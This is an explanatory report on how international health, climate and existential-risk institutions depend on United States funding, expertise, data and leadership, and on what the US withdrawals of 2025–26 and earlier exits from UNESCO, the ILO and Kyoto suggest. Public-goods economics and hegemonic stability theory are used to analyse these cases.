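# How far international existential-risk, health and climate institutions depend on the United States, and what happens if that support weakens

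## What are these institutions, and in what ways can they depend on one country?

International institutions deal with problems that no government can manage inside its own borders, such as epidemics, climate change, the spread of nuclear weapons and, more recently, the hazards of advanced artificial intelligence. Most own very little and rely on what states give them. Since the Second World War, the United States has often given more than anyone else, in money, scientists, satellites and diplomatic effort. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's second administration has left many of these institutions or stopped funding them.

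How much a weakening of American support matters depends on how heavily each institution relied on it and on what others can put in its place. In a few cases, it may affect existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers disagree about how strong that connection is. This section describes the institutions and what they received from the United States.

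### Kinds of institution

These institutions have different legal foundations, though news reports often group them together. A treaty body gives the states that signed a treaty a place to meet and someone to keep the records. The main example is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), agreed in 1992. Its members meet each year at a "conference of the parties", or COP, and a small secretariat organises the talks. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets for cutting emissions. The agreement is a separate treaty beneath the convention, so a country can leave it and stay in the convention, as the United States did during Trump's first term.

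A United Nations agency such as the World Health Organization (WHO) has its own constitution, members, dues and staff. Other parts of the UN, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices of the UN itself and have no membership for a state to resign.

Separate funds collect money and hand it out. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which is outside the UN, raises money in rounds from governments, foundations and companies, and makes grants to poorer countries. The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in a similar way. Scientific panels cost less to run. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings together scientists, most of them unpaid, to assess published research, and governments then approve a summary of their assessment.

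The last type is the informal network, in which national agencies work together without a treaty. Government institutes that test AI systems formed one in 2024, and observatories share asteroid sightings through another. These networks have hardly any budget of their own, and an agency can drop out by no longer replying to the others.

### Global public goods, and who pays for them

Much of what these bodies produce is what economists call a "global public good", something whose benefits reach people in all countries and which nobody can easily withhold from those who did not pay. The standard example is the eradication of smallpox, which left a child born today in a country that gave nothing to the campaign just as safe from the disease as one born in a country that gave a great deal. *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024), a chapter of the UN Development Programme's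 yearly report, adds the other half of the usual definition, that one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Disease control, the ozone layer and defence against asteroids meet this condition, but fish on the high seas do not, since a fish that one fleet lands is gone for the rest.

The same features make these goods hard to fund, because every government benefits from what the others spend and may be tempted to leave the spending to them. Some of these goods are also public only by choice. UNDP gives the example of television, which anyone with a receiver can watch when it is broadcast but only subscribers can watch on cable. Similarly, a satellite's climate record is a global public good only as long as its owner publishes it.

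Some of the institutions' work falls outside the definition. HIV medicine bought with a Global Fund grant mainly helps the patient who takes it, although it also makes that patient less likely to infect others. Cuts to such work can kill many people while barely affecting everyone else's protection, and cuts to other work can weaken that protection while killing few people.

States pay in two ways. An assessed contribution is a membership fee set under an agreed scale. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the WHO's scale covers 196 members and associate members, the UN calculates it mainly from the size of each economy, and the World Health Assembly, in which all members sit, approves it every two years. A voluntary contribution is money beyond the fee, and the donor often earmarks it for purposes it chooses. Assessed contributions are predictable and the organisation can spend them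 on its agreed programme, but they have covered less than 20% of the WHO's financing for several years.

Most American money for the WHO was also voluntary. The US Department of Health and Human Services, in *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, puts the dues at about $111 million a year on average and the voluntary contributions at roughly $570 million, more than four-fifths of the total.

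States are obliged to pay their dues, but the penalties for not paying are slow and mild. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, insists that the UN Charter legally requires each state to pay its share of the UN's own budgets. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reported that WHO members agreed in May 2026 to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024–25 was still unpaid.

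### Five forms of dependence

Cash is the form of support that budgets record, and it is the easiest to replace because a dollar buys the same things whichever government gives it. Members can also vote to pay more, as WHO members did in May 2025 when they raised assessed contributions by 20%, according to a WHO news release (2025).

An institution can also depend on a country for expertise. Governments lend experts to international bodies as a contribution in kind, meaning support other than cash. HHS says the United States has recalled its staff and contractors from the WHO's Geneva headquarters and its offices worldwide, and has ended official participation in the WHO's technical working groups. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had closed his department's climate office and dismissed staff who worked on global negotiations.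 A new donor can send money within days, but replacing someone who has spent fifteen years learning a disease or a negotiating text takes about fifteen years.

Institutions can also depend on one country for data and technology, such as laboratories, satellites, computing, and figures that only a national government is placed to collect. Newsmax reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had withheld the country's emissions data from the UN for the first time and was moving to end the programme that gathers it. The gap is large because the United States accounts for nearly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide that countries have emitted since 1850, according to Global Carbon Project figures in the Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Outsiders can estimate American emissions from fuel statistics and satellite readings, but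 they still rely on data that someone else publishes.

Institutions can also depend on one country for leadership in negotiations, which appears in no budget. Somebody has to draft the text, persuade reluctant governments and offer the concessions that make a deal possible. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the United States had been "instrumental in creating" both the climate convention and the Paris Agreement. He was arguing for American participation, so some flattery is likely, but few historians of those treaties would dispute the point. In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership* (2026), the law professor Mark Nevitt expected observers to judge the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye less by its results than by who took over the role the United States had left.

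Institutions can also depend on a country's legal membership, meaning its seat, its vote and the obligations that go with them. Some procedures fail without it. The UN Human Rights Council examines the record of every UN member every four to five years, and under its rules a review cannot go ahead if the country concerned sends nobody. Membership can also affect a later government's options. Presidents Obama and Biden relied on the climate convention, which the Senate had approved, to join the Paris Agreement without a new Senate vote. If the United States is outside the convention, a future president may not be able to do the same.

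It is not always clear whether a state has left. HHS regards the American exit from the WHO as legally complete. But Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, told reporters that withdrawal required a year's notice and the payment of arrears, and that Washington had only given notice, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief*. The May 2026 vote on suspending American voting rights suggests that other members still counted the United States as a member.

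A single decision can affect several of these forms of dependence at once, including some that a table of WHO donors would not cover. Trump's order *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gave notice of withdrawal, paused transfers of money and other resources, recalled staff, and took the United States out of talks on a new pandemic agreement.

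### Why a budget share misleads

Ranking institutions by the percentage of their budget that came from Washington leaves out replacement, meaning what other governments, foundations or the affected countries supply after a contributor withdraws. Two invented organisations, the Vaccine Pool and the Outbreak Laboratory Service, show how much this can matter. Each spends $100 million a year and gets 20% of it from the same state, which leaves both on the same day.

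The Vaccine Pool, an invented institution, only buys doses. Its other members pay $80 million between them, so they can close the gap by raising their payments by a quarter. They take a year to agree to this, and the Pool's total loss is the fifth of that year's doses that it can't buy.

The hypothetical Outbreak Laboratory Service collects samples from clinics in sixty countries and sends them to one laboratory, which identifies new diseases. The departing state's 20% share of the budget provided that laboratory, including its building, staff and reference collection. The other $80 million pays for clinics and couriers, who can still collect samples, but hardly anyone can now identify the diseases in them. If three-quarters of the useful work stops, and another country needs four years to build and staff a laboratory as good, the Service loses three years' work. That is fifteen times as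 much as the Pool loses from the same 20% cut. The other members could replace the missing $20 million in the first week, but that would barely shorten the wait for a new laboratory.

As a rough rule, the damage is the share of the work that stops multiplied by the time until someone replaces what has gone:

- Vaccine Pool (invented): 0.2 × 1 year = 0.2 years of work
- Outbreak Laboratory Service (invented): 0.75 × 4 years = 3 years of work

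In practice, reserves delay the effects of a funding cut, and work usually recovers gradually. Many contributions in kind never enter an organisation's accounts, so a country's published share of the budget can badly understate how much the organisation depends on it. If one rich government covers an institution's whole funding gap, the institution is solvent again but still depends just as much on a single donor, which may want something different for its money. The United States also had to consider replacements when Trump, in his order on the WHO, told officials to find "credible and transparent" partners to take over necessary work that the WHO had been doing.

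### The American decisions, January 2025 to December 2026

The main steps, in order:

- 20 January 2025: On his first day back in office Trump ordered withdrawal from the WHO. A companion order, in the Federal Register as *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), began the exit from the Paris Agreement and cancelled American financial commitments under the climate convention.
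- 4 February 2025: In an order that the Federal Register printed as *Executive Order 14199* (2025), Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council and barred payments to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. He also gave the Secretary of State 90 days to review membership of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and 180 days to review every intergovernmental organisation and treaty to which the country belonged.
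- 1 July 2025: The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most American foreign aid, stopped delivering it. The State Department took over the programmes that survived.
- 22 July 2025: The administration announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.
- 7 January 2026: Trump signed the memorandum on 66 organisations. The Treasury announced the American exit from the Green Climate Fund the next day.
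- 22 January 2026: The exit from the WHO took effect, on the American account of it.
- 27 January 2026: The exit from the Paris Agreement took effect, a year after the UN had received the notice, as the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) had set out. Trump's order had claimed that withdrawal would be effective immediately.
- 27 February 2026: The United States gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention itself. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) gives the effective date as 27 February 2027.
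- 28 September 2026: The administration gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), a Council of Europe body whose members examine one another's safeguards against corruption. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, as Lee (2026) reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away from global groups*. American membership runs out on 31 December 2026, according to Daitzman, in *The Death of International Oversight*.
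- 10 November 2026: The United States was due to become the first country to stay away entirely from its Human Rights Council review, according to the Associated Press' *The US to Become First Nation to Fully Shun a UN Human Rights Council Review*. The council had already postponed the session by a year in the hope that Washington would change its mind.

In November 2026, eighteen members of the US House of Representatives travelled to the climate summit to press for a return to the Paris Agreement. Their visit had no legal effect, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). As 2026 ends, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement, is about to leave UNESCO and GRECO, and will remain a party to the climate convention for two more months.

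### The memorandum of 7 January 2026

The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), resulted from a review that Trump had ordered the previous February. In it, Trump directs all departments and agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw from the listed organisations "as soon as possible". It lists 35 bodies as non-UN and 31 as UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes the withdrawal as ending both participation and funding.

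For the UN bodies, the instruction is narrower. Departments are to stop taking part or stop paying, and only "to the extent permitted by law". That limit matters because many of the 31 are offices or commissions within the UN, funded from the common budget to which every member owes dues. An American government can keep its diplomats away from the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, but it has no separate subscription to cancel. It can withhold a matching share of its general dues, as Trump ordered for the Human Rights Council in 2025, though this conflicts with Guterres's reading of the Charter. The climate convention is also on the UN list, but it is a treaty with its own exit clause, so the memorandum alone did not end American membership. Ending it required the notice of 27 February and a year's wait.

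The number 66 is a poor measure of how much the memorandum changed, because it counts the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, a forum of European highway laboratories and the climate convention equally. IISD, a Canadian institute that follows UN negotiations, grouped many of the entries under trade, women and population, peacebuilding and international law, research and training, and environment and sustainable development. The environment group is large and includes the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. The memorandum lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation, although two UN organisations founded it. The less noticed entries include the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which governments set up in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

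The 66 organizations that Trump's memorandum lists for withdrawal do not include several that matter for catastrophic risk, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, the Global Fund and the network of AI institutes. GRECO is not on the list either. This offers limited reassurance, because the United States can cut money, staff or data without leaving an institution, and Trump wrote in the same memorandum that his review of further findings "remains ongoing".

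## In theory, when does losing the largest contributor do the most damage?

The Vaccine Pool and the Outbreak Laboratory Service, the invented organisations in the last section, each lost 20% of their budget, but the laboratory service lost fifteen times as much work. Economists explain such gaps by asking how separate contributions combine into the protection everyone receives, and they call the rule for combining them an "aggregator". *Global Public Goods*, a survey by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), treats the aggregator as one of four properties that affect how well the world supplies a good and what kind of help is needed to supply it.

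### Four ways for contributions to combine

Economists long assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) described two other rules, one in which only the smallest contribution counts and one in which only the largest does. Scott Barrett later sorted global public goods by how many countries have to take part, from one to all of them (Anomaly 2009, a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*). Economists have since added goods that need a minimum total contribution. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries, and X is the level of the good that all of them get.

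- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Limiting climate change works this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Large emitters matter most, and Anomaly points out that the world could manage without Monaco and Montenegro.
- Best-shot: X = the largest of x₁ … xₙ. The satellite navigation system GPS is one of Barrett's examples, since one country built it and people everywhere can use it. Deflecting an asteroid is another.
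- Weakest-link: X = the smallest of x₁ … xₙ. Polio can return to any country for as long as one country still harbours it. Neither Afghanistan nor Pakistan had reached herd immunity when *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), a paper on the economics of pandemic measures, came out.
- Threshold: X = the full benefit if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is at least T, and nothing otherwise. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the UN, gives the example of an early-warning system for tsunamis. Half a network of sensors may warn nobody in time.

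Many real goods fall between these rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to an earlier paper by Hirshleifer, gives a formula for goods between summation and weakest-link. The amount of the good is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the formula gives summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it gives weakest-link. If the weights shrink gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, every country's contribution counts, but the smallest contributions have the most weight.

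A public good can also change type as work on it progresses. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot problem, but once the vaccine exists, it has to reach people in poor countries, or new strains may emerge there and spread.

### Five countries, and the largest stops

Suppose country A contributes 40, B and C 20 each, and D and E 10 each. Then A stops contributing, and for the moment the others keep contributing the same amounts.

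A summation good falls from 100 to 60. A best-shot good falls from 40 to 20, because the best remaining contributions, from B and C, are 20 each. A threshold good that needs 70 disappears, even though the remaining 60 is only 10 short.

For a weakest-link good, the contributions are usually things that countries do on their own territory, such as vaccinating children. If A stops vaccinating at home, the smallest contribution drops from 10 to 0 and everyone's protection falls with it. But a government can leave an international health body and go on vaccinating its own population, in which case the smallest contribution is still 10 and everyone's protection stays the same.

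The size of A's contribution is therefore a poor guide to the damage, except for a summation good. For a best-shot good, the loss is the gap between A's contribution and the next largest, so if B had been contributing 38, A's exit would have reduced the good by 2. For a threshold good, the damage depends on how far total contributions exceed the threshold. The five countries together were 30 above it, so losing A's 40 left the total 10 short.

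Now suppose D and E are too poor to pay for their own effort, and A had been covering their 20 on top of its own 40. A could stop everything, leaving only B and C contributing, or it could keep up its own effort and end only the aid. The table gives the results for each case. It also has an extra row for a good between summation and weakest-link, with weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 from the smallest contribution to the largest.

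| Kind of good | Before (40, 20, 20, 10, 10) | A stops its own effort (0, 20, 20, 10, 10) | A stops its own effort and the aid (0, 20, 20, 0, 0) | A stops only the aid (40, 20, 20, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Best-shot | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Weakest-link | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 70 | met | missed | missed | met |
| Between summation and weakest-link | 25 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 10 |

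Ending the aid alone removes only a fifth of the total effort and leaves the best-shot and threshold goods untouched. But it destroys the weakest-link good, so A loses its own protection even though it still spends 40 at home. In the bottom row, ending 20 of aid leaves 10 of the good, while ending 40 of A's own effort leaves 11.25. So for a disease that any country can export, the most damaging cut may be a fairly small one to the aid that keeps the poorest health systems working.

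### How other governments respond

These figures assume that other countries don't react when one gives less, but in the standard economic model of voluntary provision, they do. Each country divides its income between its own needs and the public good, taking the others' contributions as given, and it cares about the total contributed, not who contributes it. When one country gives less, the total falls, so an extra unit is worth more to the others and they give more. They don't fill the whole gap because the increase comes out of their own spending, which becomes more valuable to them as it shrinks.

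Suppose each country is satisfied when the amount it keeps for itself equals the total spent on the public good. Let A's income be 140, B's and C's 120, and D's and E's 110. With the contributions above, the total is 100 and each country has 100 left, so none of them wants to change. If A then loses interest and gives nothing, B and C each raise their contribution to 28, and D and E each raise theirs to 18. The total is now 92 and each of the four has 92 left, so they have replaced 32 of the missing 40.

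The same reasoning works for any number of countries. Let n be the number of remaining contributors, and suppose each wants to keep k times the total for itself. If the total ends up lower by d, each of them cuts its own spending by kd and gives that much more. The original cut must equal what they replace plus what is still missing:

cut = nkd + d, so d = cut ÷ (1 + nk)

Here the cut is 40, n is 4 and k is 1, so d, the fall in the total, is 8. If each of the four countries had wanted to keep nine times the total for itself, d would be about 1.1, and they would have replaced 97% of the cut. Governments spend far more at home than on any global public good, so the model, taken literally, implies that other countries replace almost all of a cut.

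That is hard to believe, given the model's assumptions. The model treats one country's contribution as a perfect substitute for another's, which is true of money but much less true of a laboratory. It also assumes that governments adjust at once and know exactly what the others give. And it leaves out whatever a country gets from its own giving, such as influence over the institution. Sandler sees such private benefits as a way to get countries to pay, as in NATO and UN peacekeeping, but a government that paid for influence has no particular reason to replace another country's money.

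Results vary widely when economists relax the assumptions. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors do not know one another's preferences, an extra dollar from one can lead the others to cut back by less than, exactly or more than a dollar. If the same holds in reverse, the others could respond to a cut by increasing their contributions by more than the amount lost.

In the standard model, A gains by leaving because it can spend its whole 140 on itself and still enjoy 92 of the public good. Sandler lists the reverse among the model's findings: a country that starts to care more about a global public good ends up worse off, because the others give less. He also notes that if a group of countries agrees to do more, outsiders may do less. A coalition that steps in for the United States might face the same problem.

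The largest contributor is harder to replace when the good is best-shot. While A does the job, a second effort is redundant, so the other countries have no reason to build capacity of their own. The 20 that B and C contributed in the example might well be zero in practice. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is worse under the best-shot rule than under summation, and that the weakest-link rule eases it because nobody can rely on others to contribute in their place. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who chose their contributions in turn. As predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Governments may not behave like experimental subjects, but they have the same incentive to free-ride.

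### When others follow the leader down

Contributors can also respond to a cut by cutting back themselves, and with a threshold good this can happen even when every government behaves sensibly. Suppose the good that needs 70 is worth 30 to each of the four countries left after A's exit. They are 10 short and could close the gap by giving 2.5 more each. B would then pay 22.5 for something worth 30. But if B expects the others to stop contributing, it does better to keep its money, because its 22.5 alone would buy nothing. The same is true of the others. Either outcome can last, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of one another, which a leader's departure can change suddenly.

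With a weakest-link good, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so countries tend to match whoever does least. If A contributes nothing, the others have no reason to contribute either, apart from any benefit that stays at home. Governments may also cut back because their voters see no reason to pay for what a richer country has abandoned, a motive the standard model leaves out.

Treaties can guard against some of this. Anomaly describes how the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries outside it once enough countries had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could leave the work to them. Treaty design does not explain all of the difference in results, because substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals were also much cheaper than substitutes for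 fossil fuels. Trade sanctions like these weaken if a very large economy leaves the treaty, since the remaining members have less trade to withhold.

Replacing aid to the poorest countries brings back free-riding, which weakest-link goods normally discourage. Suppose A has ended its aid to D and E. Reviving their effort would cost 20 a year and would be worth 15 a year to B and 15 to C. If B and C share the bill, each pays 10 and comes out 5 ahead. If B pays alone, it loses 5 while C gains 15. Whatever C does, B is better off not paying, and the same is true for C. So neither pays, and each misses out on a gain of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than sharing the bill would. According to *COVID-19 Activities*, the chances of success fall as more countries need help, and also as more countries become able to give it, because each can wait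 for more others to act.

### Does cooperation need a dominant state?

A could avoid this dilemma because it was big. If protection was worth 25 a year to A, it gained by paying the whole 20 even if nobody helped. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, drew on a point the economist Mancur Olson had made in the 1960s, that large actors have more reason than small ones to provide collective goods and to organise others to provide them.

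The economist Charles Kindleberger applied this idea to the Great Depression in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that a stable world economy needs some country to keep its market open in a slump, lend abroad when others stop and supply cash in a panic. In the 1930s Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was able but unwilling to. Political scientists drew on his argument and on Britain's dominance in the nineteenth century to develop hegemonic stability theory, the claim that international order and its public goods need one dominant state willing to bear the cost.

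The political scientist Joseph Nye gave the danger its popular name, the "Kindleberger Trap", in a column published shortly before Trump first took office. Nye (2017) warned that China, as its power grew, could repeat the American failure of the 1930s. RIETI's *China in Transition*, from a Japanese economic research institute, describes the trap more generally as a situation in which the old power stops providing public goods and the rising power is unable to take over. In a longer article, Nye attributed economic depression, genocide and world war to the absence of an American-led order in the 1930s, which is a lot to attribute to one cause. The theory also rests on very few cases, chiefly Britain and the United States, and Keohane noted in 1982 that new research on the nineteenth century was starting to cast doubt on whether Britain had really been dominant.

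Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, attacked the theory's logic. He separated a "benevolent" version, in which the dominant state pays and others benefit, from a "coercive" one, in which it makes others pay. Both versions have to assume that states cannot act collectively without the dominant state, which is most of what the theory is supposed to show. If a few medium-sized states can act together, they can take over, as B and C could, since protection is worth 30 to the pair and costs 20. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's defence of this conclusion was faulty but built another model that supported it.

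In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that cooperation is very hard to organise but rejected the view that conflict is inevitable once no state dominates. Institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so those built under a dominant state can outlast its dominance. They give governments information about one another, make new agreements easier to reach and give countries a reputation to lose if they break their word.

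Suppose B and C face the same choice every year, and each will stop paying for good if the other ever fails to pay. B gains 5 every year if it keeps paying, or 15 in the year it skips and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good for B if it values next year's gains at two-thirds or more of this year's. (If w is that fraction, the stream of fives is worth 5 ÷ (1 − w), which is at least 15 when w is at least ⅔.) But the threat only works if C can tell whether B has paid, which is easy when the institution publishes its accounts.

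Most of the debate over hegemonic stability theory concerned trade. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa 1989) reviewed the critics' objections, one of which was that free trade is not really a public good, because a country can raise tariffs against one partner and spare another. That objection has less force for eradicating polio or deflecting an asteroid, because no country can be excluded from the benefits. On this point, the theory may fit some of these institutions better than it fitted trade.

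Recent writers on the Kindleberger trap have moved towards the critics. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) describes China as unable and unwilling to lead globally, and looks to smaller groups of countries that cooperate on particular problems and are open to others joining. Buti and Bertoldi (2026), in *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap*, define the trap as having neither a dominant power nor a broad grouping that could do its work, and want Europe to assemble such a grouping. In both accounts, cooperation is possible without a single leader, but it is unclear whether anyone will organise it.

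### What each side would expect from an American withdrawal

If Kindleberger was right, institutions should lose more than the American share of their work, because other governments would also cut back, or at least fail to coordinate, and China would not fill the gap. In the version of the theory where the United States is mainly a benevolent payer, institutions should run short of money while the remaining members keep to the rules. In the version where it is mainly an enforcer, other countries should also start to fall behind on their dues and break their commitments.

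If Keohane is right, established institutions should keep going. Members should still meet, report and pay, and may agree to pay more. The difficulty should come with new problems, for which somebody has to build an institution. If Snidal is right, other states should replace the lost support well where a few rich ones gain enough to cover the cost among themselves, but poorly where success depends on many. The voluntary-provision model implies that other contributors will quickly give more, though somewhat less than the cut. Whichever argument is right, the damage should also depend on the kind of good, and should be worst where the United States was the only country able to do the job or was paying for the weakest links.

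The American case differs from the one these theorists had in mind because the United States has not lost its power. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms* (2017) summarises Zheng Chen's 2017 reply to Nye, which argued that the established power was still the strongest but refused its responsibilities, while the rising power was eager to do more but not yet capable. Chen thought American primacy gave Trump the means to act alone. If institutions fail in these conditions, that would be evidence that a leader's willingness matters, which is a narrower claim than that the world needs a dominant state.

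A donor that cuts its aid in the same year as the United States may be following the American cut or may have planned its own long before, so its actual aid should be compared with what it had intended to give. Other governments may also expect the United States to come back, as it has after some earlier withdrawals. They have less reason to pay for a replacement laboratory that takes four years to build if a new American president, due in January 2029, might reopen the old one. They may therefore replace less of the lost support when a withdrawal looks temporary than when it looks permanent.

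## What happened when the United States left international institutions in the past?

The United States has left international bodies, refused to join them or stopped paying them several times since the Second World War. The best-documented case is UNESCO, which has lost its US dues twice and stands to lose them again at the end of 2026.

### UNESCO after the 1984 exit

In December 1983 the Reagan administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave UNESCO. According to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, the administration complained that UNESCO had become politicized, promoted the rights of states over those of individuals, let its budget grow unchecked, and managed its staff and money badly. The United States left on 31 December 1984, and UNESCO lost 25% of its dues.

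After the United States left UNESCO, the remaining members quarrelled over how to respond. According to Time's *Diplomacy Drawing Back to the Board*, director-general Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow wanted to sue the United States in the World Court for the $43 million due for 1985, but the board sidestepped the proposal. It also rejected a Soviet proposal to save money by firing UNESCO's 143 American employees. Western governments demanded an immediate 25% cut in the next budget, and The Press' *U.N.E.S.C.O. donors fear for agency's future* (1985) reported that poorer countries, with Communist support, blocked it. Each member has one vote regardless of how much it pays. In 1990–91, 84 of the 163 members together paid 1.2% of the dues, so a majority could vote for spending that others would have to cover.

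After the United States left UNESCO, the countries that would have had to pay more largely avoided doing so. GAO calculated in *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992) that the regular budget for 1986–87 shrank in real terms by 14.3% a year, or about 27% from the previous two-year budget. Britain and Singapore had also left at the end of 1985, so the cut roughly matched the lost dues, and the remaining members replaced almost nothing. The standard model of voluntary provision predicts that they would have contributed more. But it assumes that they still wanted as much of the good as before, and several large donors shared the American complaints about the budget.

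Some countries paid a larger share, but of a smaller total. Time reported that the Soviet Union paid 12% of a $374 million budget in 1984, or about $45 million. By 1990–91 it paid 14.1%, or $51.4 million, which was worth less than the 1984 amount after inflation. Japan had become the largest payer, at 16%.

UNESCO's regular staff fell by 19% between 1984 and 1991, to 2,697, and it froze salaries from 1985 to 1990. It cut science by a larger percentage than the American share of its budget. Richardson, in *UNESCO Makes Do With Less*, reported that the science and engineering programmes were cut by 37% and that their professional staff fell from 167 to 126.

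The exit did not bring quick reform either. GAO found very little reform until member states elected a new director-general in November 1987, and in 1990 the State Department still thought there had been too little to justify rejoining. By 1995 President Clinton accepted that UNESCO had made major progress but said the United States could not afford to return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *UNESCO Membership*. The United States did not rejoin and resume funding until 2003, under George W. Bush. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes another motive for rejoining by then, which was to win international support for the Iraq war.

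### UNESCO since 2011

UNESCO lost American funding for a second time in 2011, this time without a US withdrawal. Its members admitted Palestine that October, and two American laws from the 1990s bar funding for any UN body that does so. President Obama opposed Palestinian membership but wanted to keep paying, and Congress did not pass the waiver he asked for. Devex's *UNESCO struggles to address major funding shortfall* reported that the United States deferred a $65 million payment due that November, and that UNESCO suspended some activities and started no new projects for the rest of the year.

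The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2014) puts the US funding withheld from UNESCO at nearly $80 million a year, 22% of its regular budget. The United States lost its vote in the General Conference in November 2013 over unpaid dues. Experts broadly agreed that UNESCO's programmes had suffered but disagreed about how much. Some worried about work that the US government valued, including Holocaust education and tsunami warning systems.

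The first Trump administration withdrew the United States from UNESCO at the end of 2018, and Israel left at the same time. UNESCO lost no American dues, because the United States had paid none for seven years. China had meanwhile become the largest payer, and Euronews' *Israel Welcomes the Move* (2025, in Arabic) describes the American return in 2023 as part of a strategy to counter Chinese influence. The Biden administration agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears.

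In July 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO for a third time. The State Department objected to Palestine's admission and to UNESCO's "globalist, ideological agenda" for development (TRT World, *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*). The American contribution is now $75 million a year, or 8% of UNESCO's total budget. Audrey Azoulay, then director-general, told UN News (2025) that the organisation was better protected because donations had grown, with private ones doubling since 2018. But she said it would have to find other money or its activities would suffer, according to The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it*.

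The fall from 22% to 8% overstates how much UNESCO has reduced its dependence on the United States, because the first figure is a share of the regular budget and the second a share of all its money. Global Issues' *Q&A* (2012) put the regular budget at just over $300 million a year and voluntary funds at another $200 million, of which the United States gave less than $1 million. On those figures, the American share of the total was about 13%, so dependence has fallen by more than a third, not by nearly two-thirds. What IGCC's *Here We Go Again* calls protection against "America risk" also had a drawback for UNESCO, because voluntary money, unlike dues, often comes earmarked.

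### Labour, climate, health and UN dues

The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, in 1977, objecting to its politics. It had paid a quarter of the ILO's budget. The ILO cut its spending, no other state followed, and the United States rejoined in 1980, just over two years after leaving.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, before the United States had ratified it. The protocol could take effect only if it was ratified by industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so without both of them the others could reach only 47%. The American rejection therefore gave Russia an effective veto. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to back its entry to the World Trade Organization,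 and the protocol took effect in 2005 without the group's largest emitter. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving, arguing that an agreement that did not cover the United States and China could not work. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets after 2012.

No other country followed the United States when it first left the Paris Agreement, although Jair Bolsonaro had threatened to take Brazil out. Nicaragua and Syria joined in the months after Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017. The exit took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days. But the administration had also stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund, after the United States had delivered only $1 billion of the $3 billion it promised.

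The first US notice of withdrawal from the WHO, in July 2020, tells us even less about the effects of leaving, because Biden cancelled it in January 2021 before it took effect. No other state left, and Germany promised extra money in the summer of 2020.

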